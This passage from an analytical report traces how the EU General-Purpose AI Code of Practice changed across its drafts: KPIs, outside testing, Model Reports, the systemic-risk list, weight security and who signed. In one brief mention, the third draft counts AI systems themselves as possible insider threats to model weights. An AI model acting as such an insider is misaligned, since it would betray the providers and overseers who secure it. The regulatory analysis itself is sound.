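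Microsoft was more specific in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent to the German government on 10 February 2025, a month before the third draft came out. It argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods of risk assessment instead of encouraging new techniques and automation. This is a strong objection to KPI 10.4.1, because a provider that automated part of its adversarial testing might find more problems in fewer hours and score worse. Microsoft also wanted to remove the six-monthly assessments that KPI 15.1 tracked, arguing that they would produce redundant documents.

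Neither paper asked the Chairs to delete all KPIs. Microsoft wanted them to be "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible". The Chairs went further, though other companies may have asked for complete removal in the written submissions or workshops. The change did not end complaints about paperwork. In an open letter on the third draft, twelve digital industry associations still found its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*.

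The argument for KPIs is that they make providers easier to compare and the Code easier to enforce. If one provider spends 75% as much effort on elicitation as on its largest project and another spends 10%, the AI Office knows where to look first. The second draft also had Signatories use common reporting templates, where available, to make such comparisons easier. With a clear target, a provider also knows when it has done enough. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final text has less detail on risk frameworks and relies more on general principles, which the firm said left "a lack of clarity".

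The objections apply most strongly to KPIs that measured effort or let the provider choose what to count. They apply less to deadlines, and the final Code still contains many. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that Signatories must send a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The second draft had no KPI for incident reporting and called only for reports "without undue delay", so the final text is more exact here than the draft with KPIs. A provider can dispute when it learned of an incident, but it cannot improve its score by redefining a project. A number written into a Measure is also part of what the Signatory promises, whereas the status of a "potential" KPI was never clear.

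The Commission has left open whether KPIs should return. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 noted the Code's lack of formal KPIs but found its reporting commitments adequate for now. Werner's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) adds that the Commission encouraged the drafters of later versions to explore performance metrics. The AI Office is expected to coordinate updates to the Code at least every two years.

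## What the changes show about the negotiation

The Chairs publicly explained the changes to the safety rules more fully than those to the transparency and copyright rules. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains 19 boxes headed "Explanation of changes", all in the part on systemic risk.

### What the Chairs' explanations reveal

The Chairs rarely identified who had asked for a change. In most boxes they referred to "stakeholders", "respondents" or "feedback", or gave no source. They named providers in four boxes, which covered outside testing, notifying the AI Office of a new model, submitting the Model Report and publishing it. In all four, the Chairs changed the text at least partly in the providers' favour. They did not name civil society groups as the source of any change.

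Together with the providers' separate workshops, this suggests that providers had more influence, but other explanations are possible. Providers would have to follow the rules, so they may have noticed more practical problems, such as how to estimate a model's computing power before training it. The Chairs also had little reason to write a box about a request they had rejected, so if providers asked for ten changes and got three, the boxes would mostly show the three.

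The boxes contain no figures either. The survey on the first draft, which COMMUNIA published, had given the drafters data on how opinion was divided, but they wrote only that "few respondents" or "some respondents" held a view.

Two of the Chairs' explanations do not match the texts. They wrote that they had eased publication by letting providers redact sensitive commercial information, but the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already allowed this in almost the same words. They also wrote that they had "clarified" that the Model Report was due when a model went on the market. The first draft had required the report earlier, so this changed the deadline rather than clarifying it. It is safer to compare the drafts directly and use the boxes only as evidence of motive.

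The third draft has similar boxes, and in some of them the Chairs give a reason for dropping KPIs that they left out of their opening statement. They considered several KPIs "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could reach the target without achieving its purpose. They added that the KPIs on sharing evaluation tools "might have created perverse incentives". Google had used the phrase "perverse incentives" in its paper on the second draft, but the Chairs may not have taken the argument from Google, because they had already warned in the first draft about KPIs that providers could circumvent.

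The table shows how three contested safety duties changed.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, with no stated exemptions | If the model may add risk or the provider lacks expertise | Unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Unless the model is similarly safe to another or the provider finds no evaluator |
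| Publishing the Model Report | Required, with redactions | Required, but a similar document is enough | Only information needed to assess and reduce risk | A summary, where needed |
| Assessing large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | If foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | If the provider identifies it as a systemic risk |

### Outside testing before release

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft required Signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or other outside evaluators could do the testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits. Recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing.

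Some participants asked the Chairs for stricter requirements, while others asked them to make outside testing entirely voluntary. Providers argued that outside evaluation was still immature and that testing could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they could not release a model until an outsider approved it.

The Chairs' compromise, Measure 16.1, required a provider to get an outside assessment of a risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith for a qualified assessor and found none could rely on its own staff. Providers could also reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their Model Report.

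In the third draft, outside assessment became the default, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", but the dispute continued. In March 2025, interface (2025), a European technology policy think tank, described mandatory assessment before release as "fiercely contested" and argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital. *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (5Rights Foundation, 2025) objected that outside assessors would look only at risks the provider had identified.

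According to a wiki article on the Code, Appendix 3.5 of the final safety chapter requires independent external evaluations unless the provider's model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or the provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

The final rule is closer to the second draft than the change in wording suggests. Both texts require outside evaluation of a model that is far better at biology than any on the market, if the provider can find an evaluator. But if a small company with no biologists releases a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one, the second draft would require outside assessment because the company lacks expertise, and the final text would not. The final rule falls between the voluntary rule that providers wanted and the testing of every model that their opponents wanted.

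The second draft counted two models as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have a very similar risk profile. In the third, the Chairs wrote stricter criteria for models derived from an existing safe model. For instance, the new model could not score noticeably higher on benchmarks of general capability. The Chairs warned that an overly broad definition of similarity could "open a big loop-hole".

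Few respondents objected to testing after release, and the Chairs made the rule more detailed in the second draft. Providers of closed models would have to give outside researchers a "safe harbour", including access to deployed models under agreed rules.

### When the AI Office sees the Model Report

Sub-Measure 20.3 required providers to send the Model Report to the AI Office before making the decisions the report covered, in particular before putting a new model on the market. Providers were concerned that this implied a need for approval, so the second draft made the report due by the time of release and only encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier.

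The final text keeps the later deadline. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office is therefore not guaranteed a chance to read the test results and object before release.

The AI Office receives the provider's general policy, called the Framework, before a model is released. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a provider to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and to give the Office access within five business days of confirming it. This leaves the Office about a week to read the Framework.

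The Chairs also removed Sub-Measure 13.8, which required the report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the provider used for its own decisions. Some respondents considered this onerous and argued that legal departments might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks, since the findings could reach the regulator.

That objection is serious, because a rule meant to reveal risks could discourage companies from looking for them. But without the rule, a provider can base its decision on a frank internal report and send the Office a more favourable one. The replacement, Measure 5.3, required the report to include the reasoning and information used to justify deployment. This limits what a provider can leave out, but an omission would be harder for the Office to detect than a difference between two documents that should be identical.

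Of the three duties, the duty to publish moved most consistently towards the providers' position, becoming weaker in every round. Providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In response, the Chairs allowed them to publish model cards or system cards instead, which many already published. The third draft narrowed the duty again, and the final text requires only summaries, and only where needed.

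### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

In the first draft, large-scale illegal discrimination was one of six risks that Signatories had to treat as systemic. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. Discrimination stayed on the second draft's list of five, but with a narrower definition that excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

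The third draft removed discrimination from the list of selected risks. Under Measure II.3.1, a provider had to assess an unlisted risk only if the provider could reasonably foresee its model posing that risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

The second condition could exclude many cases of discrimination. If a model rated job applicants unfairly because of their ethnicity, its provider could argue that much weaker models do the same, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The Act's definition of systemic risk contains the same condition, which supports this argument. But CDT pointed out that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

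Risks removed from the list were subject to fewer requirements. In the third draft, risk tiers were mandatory only for the selected risks, a change the Chairs attributed to stakeholder feedback. Providers also had to use best efforts to measure the selected risks with quantitative indicators, but not the others.

The civil society letter also warned that providers could refuse to give downstream developers information about optional risks the providers had not selected, and that the Code would be a poor model for a future standard on fundamental rights. CAIDP likewise objected that the draft had downgraded these risks to "optional". The letter cited a March 2025 MLex report that EU legislators had expressed "great concern" about the Code.

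Some criticism of the list came from industry, so the dispute was not simply between companies and civil society. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, objected to the selected risks, as it had since the first draft. It welcomed regular updates to the Code because they would let companies focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

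The final text partly restored the role of fundamental rights. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must list the risks its model could pose, based on broad types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights, and then identify which are systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, so a provider can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model.

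### The AI Office's influence

The Chairs did not always do what the AI Office suggested. The Office had said that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines, but the Chairs kept the list in the Code.

The AI Office gained influence over how the Code is interpreted. The third draft added a statement that the Code must be interpreted "in accordance with" any AI Office guidance on the Act, and the final safety chapter contains similar wording. The Office can therefore affect how Signatories apply a Measure without having it redrafted.

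The Office's legal advice during the drafting is harder to trace. In the second draft, the Chairs listed this advice among the main features of the process but did not say which changes resulted from it. If the Office told the Chairs that a duty lacked a basis in the Act, the public would see only the providers' objection and the new wording. Some apparent concessions to providers may therefore have been legal corrections.

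The changes made in the last round, from March to July 2025, are the hardest to attribute because there was no intermediate draft with explanatory boxes. In that round, the Chairs added the broader process for identifying risks to fundamental rights, which gave civil society part of what it had asked for. But members of the European Parliament, Member States or the AI Office could also have pressed for it, and the published texts do not show whose argument was decisive.

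### Changes that went against providers

The largest addition to providers' duties concerned security. The Chairs expanded the first draft's single paragraph on model weights with requirements such as a registry of every device that stores weights, 256-bit encryption and background checks on people with access.

The drafts also set a security target, "SL3", from a scale developed by RAND, a US research organisation. In the second draft, this meant protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The third draft made SL3 the minimum, called for higher levels in some circumstances, and counted AI systems as possible insider threats.

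The Chairs said they made the additions in response to requests for more concrete rules. However, providers have commercial reasons to stop competitors from stealing their models, so stricter security requirements are weak evidence that the Chairs were willing to overrule providers.

The first draft required providers to assess their Frameworks every year, and the second required it at least every six months. Microsoft objected to the shorter interval. In the final text, providers must assess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. This is a concession compared with the second draft, but the rule is still stricter than the first draft's, which had the same interval.

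The Chairs also added work that had no obvious commercial benefit. For each selected risk, the third draft required at least one scenario describing how the model could lead to harm, and the final text kept the requirement for scenarios. The third draft also said that representatives of civil society and academia who helped with evaluations should receive appropriate pay.

Optional wording in one draft sometimes became a duty in the next. The second draft says nearly 30 times that Signatories are encouraged to do something. In some cases this wording replaced a duty. For example, the first draft required providers to report near-misses as well as serious incidents, but the second only encouraged them to report near-misses. Promoting a healthy risk culture, however, was optional in the second draft and became part of a Commitment in the third.

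### Whether the drafts went beyond the Act

Providers' main legal objection was that the Chairs were creating duties that legislators had not adopted. The objection was strongest on publication, because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities but does not mention publishing risk assessments. It was weaker on outside testing, because the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Chairs argued that limiting outside assessment to specific cases was consistent with recital 114.

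In a statement on the final safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Chairs called the Code a voluntary tool and the chapter "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations. On this view, the Code can set more specific duties than the Act because a provider may choose another way to comply. This argument is less convincing if the AI Office treats the Code as the normal standard and expects non-signatories to match it.

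In the survey on the first draft, the Commission also told participants that the final Code should reflect submissions "as far as possible" while ensuring a "convincing implementation of the legal framework". The drafters could therefore drop a widely supported proposal or keep one that providers strongly opposed.

### Who signed

By the beginning of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the full Code. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Providers had made the same objection during the drafting, so the Chairs' concessions did not satisfy all of them.

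Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. That chapter contains the rules on outside testing, Model Reports and systemic risks, so for xAI at least, the most contested safety duties were not the main obstacle to signing.

The signatures are limited evidence of what providers thought of the text. A company could dislike several Measures and still sign because it wanted a simpler way to demonstrate compliance.
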